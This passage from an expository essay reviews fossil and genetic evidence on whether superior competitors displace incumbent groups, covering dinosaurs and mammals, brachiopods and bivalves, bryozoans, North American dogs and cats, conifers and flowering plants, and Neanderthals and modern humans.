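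Multituberculates are more likely to have held these small animals back. They were most diverse just after the impact and declined in the late Paleocene, as eutherians diversified. Brocklehurst and colleagues conclude that older mammal groups already filled many of the ecological roles that therians might have evolved into. This fits the evidence from the southern continents, where therians were rare until other old mammal groups had dwindled around the time of the impact.

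The evidence has weak points. One of the four Mesozoic datasets did not show therians as unusually confined, and the relatives of marsupials showed no clear shift across the boundary. The value for the first few million years after the impact is only just below the simulated range. Timing alone also can't show whether early rodents and primates moved in as the multituberculates declined or caused the decline, which would be competitive displacement. The late Paleocene climate was warming and forests were becoming richer, and the team acknowledges that these changes might explain part of the pattern without any effect from incumbents.

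The method is least informative about large mammals, for which dinosaurs matter most. All the Mesozoic eutherians in the dataset were small except for two of medium size, so there are no large ones to compare with those that came later. Brocklehurst and colleagues accept that the loss of the dinosaurs explains why mammals could become large. The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different ecological roles. Dinosaurs kept mammals from becoming large, a restriction that ended within a million years of the impact. Many roles for small animals opened to therians only several million years later, because older mammals had kept them out.

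### Were the dinosaurs already in decline?

If dinosaurs had been dwindling for millions of years, the asteroid may only have finished off an already weakened group. Sakamoto, Benton and Venditti (2016), in *Dinosaurs in decline tens of millions of years before their final extinction*, tested for such a decline using family trees of 420 and 614 species. For each species, they counted the branching points between it and the root of the tree. This count rises over time while new species appear faster than old ones die out, and falls once extinctions outpace new species. For dinosaurs as a whole, the downturn came about 24 million years before the impact. For the three main groups taken separately, it came 48 to 53 million years before. Only the duck-billed and horned dinosaurs, 14% of the species, kept diversifying.

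*Dinosaur diversification rates were not in decline prior to the K-Pg boundary* (2020) objected that the evolutionary trees were out of date, that support for a downturn varied between them, and that some choices of method may have favoured finding one. Sakamoto, Benton and Venditti replied in *Strong support for a heterogeneous speciation decline model in Dinosauria* (2021) that the critics had misunderstood the model and tested a different one.

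*Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* (Condamine, Guinot and colleagues, 2021) is based directly on fossils, with more than 1,600 finds of 247 species in six families. Its statistical model estimated how often species arose and died out, and how likely they were to leave fossils. The model showed a decline from about 76 million years ago, which the paper attributes mainly to a cooling climate and a loss of variety among the plant-eaters. It estimated that horned dinosaurs fell from about 15 species to 2, and duck-billed dinosaurs from about 20 to 13. Both studies found a decline, but they differ on which groups were affected, as the horned dinosaurs were the worst hit in this study and among the exceptions in the other.

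Other researchers blame gaps in the fossil record for the apparent decline. Christopher Dean of University College London and his colleagues examined about 8,000 North American fossils from the last 18 million years of the Cretaceous. Hunt reported for CNN that these fossils, taken at face value, show a peak about 75 million years ago and then a fall. The team used occupancy models, which separate the chance that an animal lived in a place from the chance that anyone would find its fossils there. In a statement carried by Technology Networks, they attributed the apparent fall to rising mountains and a retreating sea, which left fewer fossil-bearing rocks from the end of the Cretaceous.

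Condamine and colleagues had anticipated this objection. In their data, the last few million years before the impact have more finds per species than any earlier part of the Cretaceous. But that figure covers only the species people have found. Most of what is known about the last dinosaurs comes from the Hell Creek Formation and its surroundings in the northern United States, and even thousands of bones from one region are not evidence about animals that lived where no rock of the right age survives.

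In October 2025, a team led by Andrew Flynn of New Mexico State University added evidence from a second region, the Naashoibito Member, a rock unit in New Mexico. Earlier work had dated its dinosaurs to about 70 million years ago, so some species seemed to have vanished millions of years before the impact. Science News' *Dinosaurs were thriving before the asteroid hit, new analysis suggests* describes how Flynn's team combined magnetic reversals with argon dating of crystals in the rock. The youngest crystals are 66.38 million years old, so the dinosaurs lived within about 380,000 years of the impact. They also differed from those at Hell Creek. The main plant-eater in New Mexico was the long-necked *Alamosaurus*, which is not found at Hell Creek, and the duck-billed dinosaurs included crested ones.

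The find weakens the case for decline in North America but does not settle the matter. Thierry Adatte of the University of Lausanne told Science Media Centre Spain that a rich fauna at one moment is compatible with a slow loss of species since 76 million years ago, and that the study covers only one continent. A 2022 study of Chinese eggshells, mentioned in Cosmos, suggested a decline there in the last two million years before the extinction. *Mechanistic phylodynamic models do not provide conclusive evidence that non-avian dinosaurs were in decline* (Allen, Volkova Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) ran two models on four family trees, and the results depended on the tree and on how the model treated missing fossils.

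None of this shows that mammals caused the decline. Condamine and colleagues tested ten possible influences, including temperature, sea level and several groups of plants, but not mammals. Sakamoto and colleagues suggested that the decline left room for mammals to spread. If so, it did not make room for large mammals. KION reported an estimate that *Alamosaurus* weighed more than 30 tons, and no known mammal grew large until it and its kind had died out. A group can lose many of its species and still stay dominant if the surviving species keep using the same resources.

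### How a position stays closed and then opens

Jablonski contrasts incumbency with a "double wedge", in which one clade shrinks as its rival expands. Dinosaurs and mammals show no double wedge in body size, because large mammals appeared after the dinosaurs had gone, not gradually during the Cretaceous.

An incumbent can hold out this long because a newcomer has to evolve into the position step by step. A lineage of 1-kilogram mammals can't become 50-kilogram grazers without first passing through the sizes in between. Dinosaurs hatched from eggs, so even giants spent part of their lives at those sizes, and many young dinosaurs were there to compete with the mammals for food or prey on them. If a slightly larger mammal left fewer young than one small enough to hide, selection would have kept the lineage small, however well a large mammal might have done. In the competition equations, too,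 the first arrival can keep out a better rival. Fossils can't show this selection at work, but it would explain why mammals did not displace the dinosaurs in 165 million years.

It would also explain why mammals did not take over when single dinosaur species went extinct. Sakamoto told Science News that when a relative of *Triceratops* died out, something similar replaced it. Another horned dinosaur was already large and already ate tough plants, so it could fill the role much sooner than a mammal could evolve to. Mammals had the chance only when all the possible dinosaur replacements disappeared at once.

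After that, evolution did not have to be especially fast. Growing from half a kilogram to 50 in 700,000 years is a hundredfold increase, but with a new generation every two years it averages little more than a thousandth of one per cent per generation. Mammals could probably have grown that much at almost any time in the Mesozoic if larger individuals had done better. This case fits Moravec's rule poorly. If mammals already had a superior metabolism or nervous system, it did not let them become large while the large dinosaurs were alive, and if they became superior only later, they could not have displaced dinosaurs that were already extinct.

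All the non-avian dinosaurs died out, from the horned plant-eaters to the tyrannosaurs. Dinosaurs are no longer the largest land animals, but they still have about 11,000 living species, all of them birds, compared with roughly 6,500 species of mammals. Mammals also didn't fill every role left vacant. In South America, terror birds, which were dinosaurs, were among the top predators for much of the 60 million years after the extinction.

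## Clams, bryozoans and wild dogs: fossil groups tested for competition

The dinosaurs and the sparassodonts fit Moravec's rule badly, but two cases can't show how often a better competitor drives out a whole group. Palaeontologists have long suspected competition in other cases where one clade shrank while a similar one spread. Since 2015, several teams have tested some of the best-known examples statistically, with mixed results.

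### Why crossing curves do not prove competition

Palaeontologists can rarely count the individuals in an extinct population, so they usually measure a clade's dominance by its number of genera. They plot that number over time for two clades. If the newcomer overtakes the incumbent, the plot alone is not enough to show that the newcomer pushed the incumbent aside.

The lines can cross without any competition. Suppose an old group always has 100 genera, while a younger one starts with 50 and grows by 1% every million years. The younger group takes the lead after about 70 million years, although neither has affected the other. The old group's share of the total has meanwhile fallen from two-thirds to half. Shares are especially misleading because one group's share can't rise unless the other's falls. Even if the old group does lose genera, a change in climate may have harmed it and suited the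 newcomer. The curves also don't show whether the two groups used similar resources, as Balisi and Van Valkenburgh caution in *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* (2020).

A better test, which Tarquini and colleagues also applied to the sparassodonts, uses the rates of origination (the appearance of new genera) and extinction that produce each curve. If two groups compete, a rise in one group's diversity should slow origination or speed up extinction in the other, and this effect should still be detectable after accounting for temperature and other factors.

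### Brachiopods and clams

Brachiopods look like clams but belong to a separate branch of animal life. They were among the most diverse animals of the sea floor until the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. After that, bivalves (clams, mussels, oysters and their relatives) had more genera than brachiopods. Many members of both groups sit on the sea floor and filter food from the water, so palaeontologists long regarded them as competitors.

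The American palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski turned this idea into a model with the same general form as the equations for two competing species, but counting genera instead of individuals. In it, brachiopods diversify more slowly when there are more bivalve genera. If the model is right, brachiopods should have declined well before the mass extinction, and bivalve diversification should have slowed toward the present. Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, tested these predictions against 153,011 fossil occurrences of brachiopods and 179,030 of bivalves. Neither prediction held. Brachiopods were highly diverse in the Permian, and bivalves have diversified rapidly and without a pause over the past 66 million years.

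Gould and Calloway had already argued against competition in 1980, describing brachiopods and bivalves as "ships that pass in the night". They thought the two groups had similar histories until the mass extinction hit brachiopods harder and left bivalves ahead. Newer data support this. Guo and colleagues estimate that the extinction rate of brachiopods during the event was almost double that of bivalves. Several orders of brachiopods died out, while all the main groups of bivalves survived. The surviving brachiopod orders later recovered, and by the Middle to Late Jurassic they were as diverse as they had been in the Permian.

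Bivalves recovered first, but brachiopods began to diversify again within about two million years, with bivalves all around them. The delay may have had more to do with heat than with an incumbency effect. Sea temperatures were exceptionally high just after the extinction, and brachiopods produced few new genera until the water cooled, while bivalves diversified in the hot water.

In 2015, Lee Hsiang Liow and her colleagues concluded that the histories of bivalves and brachiopods were linked. They found that high extinction among bivalves helped to predict later origination among brachiopods, as if the loss of bivalves had given brachiopods room. This is an example of Granger causality, a concept from economics. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other beyond what is possible with the rest of the available information. This is weaker than causation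 in the everyday sense, since a falling barometer helps to forecast rain without causing it.

A mass extinction could link bivalve losses to the origin of new brachiopods without any competition. It kills many bivalves and many brachiopods, and the survivors of both groups then diversify, so bivalve losses will precede new brachiopods even if neither group affects the other. Guo and colleagues point out that in the 2015 analysis brachiopod extinction also "caused" brachiopod origination, so the analysis could not separate the effect of losing bivalves from the effect of the mass extinction. A later reanalysis by Reitan and Liow confirmed the link from bivalve extinction, but its best model also had brachiopod origination causing bivalve origination, which makes little sense if the two groups were competitors.

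The two studies also tested different things. Liow's team related one group's rates to the other's over nearly 500 million years. Guo's team concentrated on the Permian to the Jurassic and asked whether the number of bivalve genera, sea temperature, predators or other factors explained the rates. They too found that brachiopods produced fewer new genera when bivalves were diverse. But bivalves also produced fewer at those times, and the pattern appeared only in periods that included the recovery from a mass extinction, not in the calmer early and middle Permian or the Middle and Late Jurassic. The link was also strongest for burrowing bivalves, even though bivalves living on the surface share more food and space with brachiopods and should compete with them more.

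The 2023 explanation therefore accounts for the 2015 result, but it is harder to explain the 2023 findings by competition. Even if Liow's link does reflect competition, it shows only that brachiopods gained when bivalves suffered, not that bivalves caused the brachiopods' fall. But Guo's team looked for causes only up to the end of the Jurassic, about 143 million years ago. Much of today's gap between the two groups opened later, as bivalves diversified and brachiopods failed to keep up, and the team does not settle what held brachiopods back.

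Individual bivalves can harm individual brachiopods. In cage experiments by the biologist Charles Thayer, mussels raised the death rate of brachiopods, especially when there were no predators. Yet brachiopods still live in the sea, and in some places they far outnumber bivalves.

### Bryozoans that grow over their rivals

Bryozoans are tiny animals that live in colonies, many of which spread as crusts over rocks and shells. When two colonies meet, one often grows over the other, and their hard skeletons can preserve the result. Bryozoan fossils are therefore unusual in providing direct evidence of which side usually wins. Members of one group, the cheilostomes, routinely overgrow members of an older group, the cyclostomes. If winning such contests decides the fate of whole groups, the effect should be visible in the bryozoan fossil record.

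Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021), in *When fossil clades 'compete'*, compiled 40,190 fossil occurrences of cheilostome and cyclostome bryozoans from the past 150 million years, more than twice as many as earlier bryozoan studies had used. Within local fossil assemblages, cheilostomes' average share of species overtook that of cyclostomes about 85 to 75 million years ago. Worldwide, cheilostomes overtook cyclostomes in number of genera about 77 to 69 million years ago. The local change seems to have come slightly earlier, as we would expect if cheilostomes outcompeting cyclostomes on individual rocks and shells had led to the global change.

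The team tested for such a link with equations that describe how one rate might follow another. In simplified form, the main equation is

dX2 = −α·(X2 − μ2 − β·(X1 − μ1))·dt + σ·dB

X1 and X2 are the logarithms of two rates, such as cheilostome extinction and cyclostome extinction, and μ1 and μ2 are their averages. If β is zero, random shocks (σ·dB) push X2 away from its average and it drifts back at a speed set by α. A high X1 raises the level toward which X2 drifts if β is positive, and lowers it if β is negative. X2 takes time to respond, so earlier changes in X1 help to predict it, as Granger causality requires. For each pair of series, the team compared five possibilities: no relationship, X1 influencing X2, X2 influencing X1, each influencing the other, and shared shocks without any influence.

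If cheilostomes had displaced cyclostomes, faster cheilostome origination should have slowed cyclostome origination or sped up cyclostome extinction. In both comparisons, the model with no relationship had the most support. The local share of species also had no detectable link to either group's global origination or extinction rate.

The clearest link was between the two extinction rates. A model in which each influenced the other had 44% of the support, against 11% for no relationship. The best estimates of β were 0.52 from cheilostomes to cyclostomes and 0.33 in the other direction, though both uncertainty ranges include zero. Positive values mean that losses in one group tended to go with losses in the other. There was also very weak evidence that cyclostomes produced more new genera after cheilostomes lost some, which would fit competition better than linked extinctions do.

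Lidgard and colleagues caution that their data include too few counts of actual overgrowth to test its effect directly, and that a group's share of species is only a rough guide to how much space it occupied. They also note that the series cover just 33 intervals of geological time, so the analysis could miss a modest effect, and that much of the known Late Cretaceous increase in bryozoans comes from one shallow sea over northern Europe. Other regions may have had a different history.

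Still, cyclostomes persisted without a sustained worldwide decline while the cheilostomes that regularly grew over them kept diversifying. Some cyclostomes may avoid contact through the way they reproduce or settle on new surfaces. Cheilostomes do nearly exclude cyclostomes from some places, such as hard surfaces under Antarctic ice shelves, an example mentioned in *Competition drives the dispersal dynamics of two cup coral morphs*. Losing most encounters can therefore exclude a group from some habitats without threatening the group as a whole.

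### Dogs and cats in North America

The evidence for competition is stronger among North American dogs. The dog family arose about 40 million years ago in North America and produced more than 130 species there, in three subfamilies. The Hesperocyoninae died out about 15 million years ago, and the Borophaginae, some of which could crack bones, died out about 2 million years ago. All living dogs, including wolves and foxes, belong to the third, the Caninae.

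Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues (2015), in *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids*, found that competition from other meat-eaters explained the rise and fall of these subfamilies better than climate or body size did. According to HeritageDaily's *Competition from the ancestors of cats drove the extinction of many species* (2015), the team used more than 2,000 fossils and concluded that the arrival of cats from Asia contributed to the extinction of as many as 40 dog species. That is up to about three in ten of the dog species known from the continent, though cats were not necessarily the only cause of these extinctions.

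Cats reduced the survival of ancient dogs, but dogs had no comparable effect on cats. The researchers took this to mean that cats were more efficient predators, though they inferred that efficiency largely from the outcome.

The dates also limit how much cats can explain. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh found that extinction among the Hesperocyoninae accelerated about 29 million years ago and again around 20 million years ago, and that extinction among the Borophaginae began to exceed origination around 20 million years ago. They date the arrival of cats to about 10 million years ago. Other palaeontologists favour a date several million years earlier, but even that is after both declines had begun. Cats may have contributed to the final disappearance of the Borophaginae, but the earlier losses must have had another cause. Other candidates include rival dogs, bear-dogs and false sabre-toothed cats,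 an extinct group of cat-like hunters. Silvestro's conclusion does not depend on cats alone, because it involves competition from several groups of carnivores.

Balisi and Van Valkenburgh describe another pattern that may have made the extinct subfamilies vulnerable. Each began with small dogs that ate a mixed diet and later produced large species that ate mostly meat. Each subfamily began to decline around the time those specialists appeared. Yet the large meat-eaters did not die out at a clearly higher rate than other dogs, so specialisation does not fully explain the decline either. Climate may also have contributed, since extinction across the dog family was higher in cooler periods.

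The Caninae apparently did not suffer from competition with cats. Quental, one of the 2015 team, told Agência FAPESP that some Caninae species died out but others replaced them. His team assumes that ecological differences protected the subfamily. Even in the strongest animal case here, only two of the dog family's three subfamilies died out, and the Caninae spread to most of the world.

### Conifers and flowering plants

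Flowering plants came to dominate most land vegetation, and to outnumber other plants in species, between about 125 and 80 million years ago. Earlier forests had consisted largely of gymnosperms, seed plants without flowers, such as pines and other conifers. Botanists long taught that flowering plants had outcompeted them. Condamine, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *The rise of angiosperms pushed conifers to decline during global cooling*, tested this for conifers, using fossils and family trees of living species. Conifer extinction increased between 110 and 100 million years ago and has stayed high since. The team concluded that the spread of flowering plants explained the increase better than climate or the passage of time.

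In the fossil analysis, the number linking conifer extinction to the diversity of flowering plants had a 95% range of 0.72 to 1.05. The range for temperature was −0.027 to −0.014, meaning that extinction was higher in cooler climates. Both ranges exclude zero, so there is evidence for both effects, but the two numbers have different units, so their sizes alone don't show which effect was larger. Timing is a better guide, because the climate was warm when conifer extinction first increased. Cooling can't easily explain that increase, although it could have added to later losses.

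The family trees support the same conclusion, but less firmly. Condamine and colleagues scored each model by how well it fitted the trees, with a penalty for complexity. The table shows how far each of the five explanations falls behind the best one, which is set at zero. Statisticians commonly treat a gap below 2 as negligible and one above 10 as decisive.

| What conifer extinction depends on | Gap, average over 100 dated trees | Gap, a tree published in 2018 |
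|---|---|---|
| Flowering plants | 0 | 0 |
| Time alone | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Nothing (a constant rate) | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Temperature | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Atmospheric carbon | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The model that tied conifer extinction to flowering plants scored best both times, but even a model with a constant extinction rate did not score much worse. On the 2018 tree, a model in which flowering plants slowed the appearance of new conifer species, without affecting extinction, scored almost as well as the best model.

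On that tree, conifer lineages split at an estimated rate of 0.164 per million years. Their estimated extinction rate is 0.148 in a world without flowering plants and would be 0.165 if all plants had flowers. That increase is only 12%, but because the splitting and extinction rates were already close, it would turn slow growth in the number of lineages into very slow decline. Conifers had diversified slowly even before flowering plants appeared, which Botany One's *Flowering plants spelled the end of gymnosperm dominance* links to their slow growth and late maturity.

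How the plants interacted is harder to reconstruct. According to *The stepwise rise of angiosperm-dominated terrestrial ecosystems*, the first known large pieces of wood from flowering plants date from the Cenomanian, which began about 100 million years ago. Conifer extinction had already increased by then, so tall flowering trees probably did not start the decline, though smaller flowering plants could still have crowded out conifer seedlings. The same review describes a Colombian forest from the last few million years before the dinosaurs died out, in which flowering plants had the greatest variety of forms but gymnosperms still dominated the canopy.

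This is the strongest of the four cases for competitive displacement, but like the other three it fell short of complete exclusion. Conifers lost much of the warm tropics but still form vast forests in the cold north. *Insights on the persistence of pines (Pinus species) in the Late Cretaceous* notes that another group of gymnosperms, the Bennettitales, which looked somewhat like cycads, died out. The cause of their extinction was not tested in the conifer models.

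### How rare is competitive exclusion on the sea floor?

These four cases can't show how often superior competitors succeed, because researchers chose them where competition already looked likely. That should make positive results more common than in a random sample of clades. Even so, clear fossil examples have been hard to find. Strotz and Lieberman (2023) acknowledge this in *The end of the line*, then propose steam locomotives as a guide to the pattern competition would leave.

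Klompmaker and Finnegan (2018) examined the question on a smaller scale, in modern and fossil communities of sea-floor animals, and concluded that competitive exclusion is extremely rare there (*Extreme rarity of competitive exclusion in modern and fossil marine benthic ecosystems*). *Within-host adaptive speciation of commensal yoyo clams leads to ecological exclusion* mentions numerous other studies that found little evidence of exclusion in such communities, and a common explanation is that predators and disturbance interrupt the competition. For example, crabs or storms that keep killing mussels leave space for weaker competitors. The simple competition equations leave out such interruptions.

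This evidence has limits even when it covers both living and fossil communities. A bed of shells can mix animals that lived centuries apart, so two species may look like neighbours when one had already replaced the other. Soft-bodied competitors seldom leave fossils. In living communities, a species that lost completely is no longer there to observe, so the survivors may be the ones that could coexist all along. Results from the sea floor also do not apply directly to land, where a tree may occupy the same spot for centuries and a large predator has few enemies to keep its numbers down.

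## Neanderthals and modern humans

Neanderthals were a kind of human that lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago, soon after modern humans arrived from Africa. Both made stone tools, hunted and lived in small bands. If superior intelligence ever decided a contest between two species in nature, it was most likely this one. DNA from both shows that they interbred, so Neanderthals may have descendants among modern humans, a possibility that did not arise with the dinosaurs or the sparassodonts.

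### Arrival, overlap and disappearance

Modern humans had reached the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, by about 120,000 years ago, but they settled Europe much later. Some of the earliest known modern humans in Europe come from Ranis, a cave site in Germany, and radiocarbon dating places their bones between about 49,500 and 42,200 years ago. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) puts the overlap with Neanderthals in Europe at 5,000 years or more. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* gives 3,000 to 5,000 years. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) cites 10,000 to 15,000 years, but that figure includes the Levant.

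The date of the Neanderthals' disappearance is also uncertain. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) places it between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, and mentions possible survivors in the Urals until 34,000 to 31,000 years ago. Late dates need caution because so little radioactive carbon remains in bones this old. If 1% of the carbon in a 50,000-year-old bone is modern contamination, the bone appears to be only about 36,000 years old.

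Although Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe as a whole, they did not necessarily meet in every region. Radiocarbon dates for bone tools suggest that they did not overlap at all in Belgium, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026). If Neanderthals had already gone, modern humans moved onto empty land there, and the local replacement was opportunistic.

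### Modern humans who left no descendants

The people of Ranis were not the ancestors of later Europeans. Sümer and colleagues sequenced DNA from six of them and from a woman found at Zlatý kůň, about 230 kilometres away in Czechia. She was roughly as closely related to two of the Ranis individuals as a second cousin. All seven belonged to a population of only about 300 breeding individuals, and the team found no trace of this population in later people. Two other early modern humans, from Oase in Romania and Ust'-Ishim in Siberia, also belonged to groups that contributed little or nothing to later populations.

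Modern humans had failed to establish themselves before. Those who lived in the Levant more than 100,000 years ago seem to have belonged to lineages that died out. Still earlier, some relatives of modern humans interbred with Neanderthals, and the Neanderthal population absorbed their descendants. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* dates this interbreeding to about 200,000 years ago. *Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on Neanderthal origins, cites estimates of 300,000 to 200,000 years ago and attributes about 5% of Neanderthal ancestry to it.

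These cases are valuable because failed arrivals rarely leave evidence. They show that the abilities of modern humans did not guarantee success. Neanderthals did not necessarily keep the newcomers out, since a group of a few hundred can die out after several harsh winters, and later modern humans may have replaced the earlier ones.

### Interbreeding and absorption

Neanderthals contributed roughly 2% of the ancestry of people outside Africa today. To find out when the interbreeding happened, geneticists measure the length of the Neanderthal segments in a genome. A child with one Neanderthal parent inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes. In each later generation, chromosomes exchange pieces, which breaks the Neanderthal segments into shorter ones. Longer segments therefore indicate more recent interbreeding.

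The Neanderthal segments in the Ranis and Zlatý kůň genomes are long. Sümer and colleagues estimated that these people lived 56 to 98 generations after the interbreeding, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years per generation. The best-preserved Ranis individual lived between 46,580 and 43,400 years ago, so the interbreeding took place about 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. In *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (2024), Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues compared Neanderthal segments in more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes and dated the interbreeding to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Unraveling Human History* (2024), which summarises both studies, describes a period of about 7,000 years centred on 47,000 years ago. Earlier estimates were much wider. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal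 Introgression Dating* lists one range of 86,000 to 37,000 years ago.

Both 2024 studies trace nearly all surviving Neanderthal DNA to this one extended period, before the ancestors of today's non-Africans had spread far apart. Interbreeding also happened later in Europe. The man from Oase and four people from Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria had Neanderthal ancestors within about the previous 10 to 20 generations. But these groups left few or no descendants, and much of the Neanderthal ancestry they had acquired in Europe was lost with them.

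Mixed families were probably uncommon. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026) analysed 715 ancient Europeans and found that Neanderthal ancestry increased slightly from the south-east to the north-west. Its simulations reproduced this gradient if modern humans spread from the south-east and rarely interbred with Neanderthals. The share of Neanderthal ancestry may have been 6 to 10% at first, before natural selection removed many harmful Neanderthal variants. If a founding population of 5,000 modern humans owed a tenth of its ancestry to Neanderthals, that would be the contribution of 500 Neanderthals, out of a population that researchers put at between 5,000 and 70,000. The founding population's true size is unknown, so this indicates only the rough scale.

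Amadei and colleagues ask whether absorption could account for the whole disappearance. In their model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal tribes and have children there, and neither species has an advantage. If newcomers make up a fraction x of the tribe each time, the Neanderthal share of its genes after j rounds is

q = (1 − x)^j

If newcomers replace 2% of the population every 100 years, the Neanderthal share halves in about 3,400 years and drops to 0.5% in about 26,000. The team concludes that such small-scale immigration could have almost eliminated Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

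If so, the last Neanderthals should have had a lot of modern human ancestry, but their genomes don't show this. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no sign of recent modern human ancestors in genetic data from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. A late Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia had only about 2% modern human ancestry. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge the Vindija result and suggest that such individuals came from isolated communities that few immigrants had reached. That explanation becomes harder to defend as more late Neanderthals are found to be unmixed. On present evidence, modern humans absorbed part of the Neanderthal population and the rest died out.

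### Cognition and technology

Many researchers have attributed modern humans' replacement of Neanderthals to superior minds, perhaps with better language or a greater capacity for symbolic thought. The evidence is mainly archaeological. While both species lived in Europe, and for ten thousand years afterward, art became much more common, tools became more varied and complex, and population density rose two- to tenfold in many places.

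Kolodny and Feldman give several reasons for caution about the idea that superior culture drove the replacement. The cultural change may have resulted from the replacement, since people who enter new country and meet strangers have new problems to solve and new ideas to copy. If superior culture had driven the expansion, archaeologists should find a continuous trail of it from Africa through the Levant to Europe, but no clear trail exists. Before the replacement, the two species' tools in the Levant were indistinguishable. In Siberia, East Asia and Australia, the full set of new behaviours appeared only 10,000 to 20,000 years later, though modern humans had settled there without it.

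It is also often unclear whether Neanderthals or modern humans made a particular set of tools. Sümer and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about which of Europe's tool styles from this period belong to Neanderthals. DNA from bones at Ranis showed that modern humans made one style, found across central and north-western Europe. Without bones, archaeologists may be tempted to credit the more sophisticated tools to modern humans, which would make any comparison of the two groups' tools circular.

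*Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* cites growing evidence that Neanderthals had symbolic behaviour, complex technology and a flexible diet, and that their teeth and skeletons matured at much the same pace as those of modern humans. Some of this evidence is disputed. For example, bones found in anatomical order at Spy in Belgium suggest that Neanderthals buried their dead, but some researchers question that interpretation.

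This evidence does not prove that Neanderthals and modern humans had equal minds. Researchers have not found a clear difference in ability from skulls and genomes, and artefacts show only what people did in particular circumstances, not everything they could do. The case for superior cognition therefore relies heavily on the fact that modern humans outlasted Neanderthals. The two species also differed in history and population density, either of which could affect how quickly inventions spread.

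### Competition and climate in simulations

Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated how Neanderthals and modern humans moved and interacted across a changing Ice Age landscape. Abrupt climate swings had important effects in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but did not cause the overall extinction. The model produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. According to Archaeology's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020), Timmermann thought their advantages might have included better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems and higher birth rates. In a statement from his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, he called the Neanderthals' disappearance "the first major extinction caused by our own species".

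The simulation tests the climate explanation more directly than it tests modern human superiority. It includes a reconstruction of the climate, so it can show whether climate change was severe enough to remove Neanderthals under the model's other assumptions. Timmermann set the modern human advantage by adjusting a number until the extinction looked right, not by measuring tools or bones, and his result doesn't identify what the advantage was.

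Other arguments for competition work by elimination. One study ruled out a volcanic eruption as the cause of the Neanderthals' extinction and blamed modern humans instead. In Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?*, the Neanderthal specialist Clive Finlayson called this the default argument and demanded direct evidence: "Show it!" He added that ruling out one eruption does not rule out other changes in the environment.

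### Small numbers without a rival

There may have been so few Neanderthals that they could have died out without any rival. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues tested this in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), using software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals. They gave Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers and left modern humans out. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people ten times each, with each run covering 10,000 years.

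Inbreeding alone was rarely enough. With the range of harmful genes estimated for modern humans, only populations of 50 were in danger. The Allee effect, a drop in reproduction when a population becomes sparse, was much more dangerous. Partners are harder to find in a thinly populated region, and there are fewer people to help with hunting and childcare. The team used the equation

E = p·N/(N + A)

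where E is the fraction of women who give birth in a year, p is that fraction when numbers are not a problem, N is the population, and A is the strength of the effect. They set p at 0.33, or one birth every three years. With 1,000 people and A at 301, E falls to 0.25, or one birth every four years. All ten simulated populations of that size then died out.

Hunter-gatherer women today have children 2.3 to 5.4 years apart on average, depending on the group, so a four-year gap is ordinary. But nobody has measured A for Neanderthals, and the team searched separately at each population size for the value that would cause extinction. In their simpler model without chance events, a gap of 3.84 years was enough to wipe out even a population of 70,000. The study therefore shows how small a drop in births could cause extinction, but not whether a small population caused such a drop.

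*Living on the edge* reports a similar result for deaths, from another population model. In the model, Neanderthals died out in 10,000 years when survival fell by as little as 0.4%, and in under 2,000 years when survival among the youngest children fell by less than 1.5%. Archaeologists could hardly detect such small declines, which could result from losing a little food to a rival or from many other causes.

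Genetic evidence from 2026 weakens the case that inbreeding contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. Deformities in the El Sidrón skeletons suggest that some Neanderthals were inbred, and Neanderthals from the Altai Mountains in Siberia had parents who were close relatives. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues did not find such inbreeding in their late Neanderthals from north-western Europe, who apparently lived in larger or better-connected groups. Harmful mutations had not built up over time either. Early modern humans showed similar signs of inbreeding to Neanderthals. Long stretches in which both copies of the genome match made up 7.2% of the Zlatý kůň woman's genome and 7.0% of the Vindija Neanderthal's.

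Small population size also doesn't easily explain the timing of the extinction, since Neanderthals had been few for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can survive for a long time before chance events wipe it out. They also suggest that modern humans hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal bands and isolating them from one another, in which case modern humans would have contributed without competing for food.

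### Replacement without an advantage

Kolodny and Feldman assume that the two species competed, but their model is neutral, meaning that a band's species has no effect on its chances. Modern humans occasionally arrive from Africa, but no Neanderthals migrate there.

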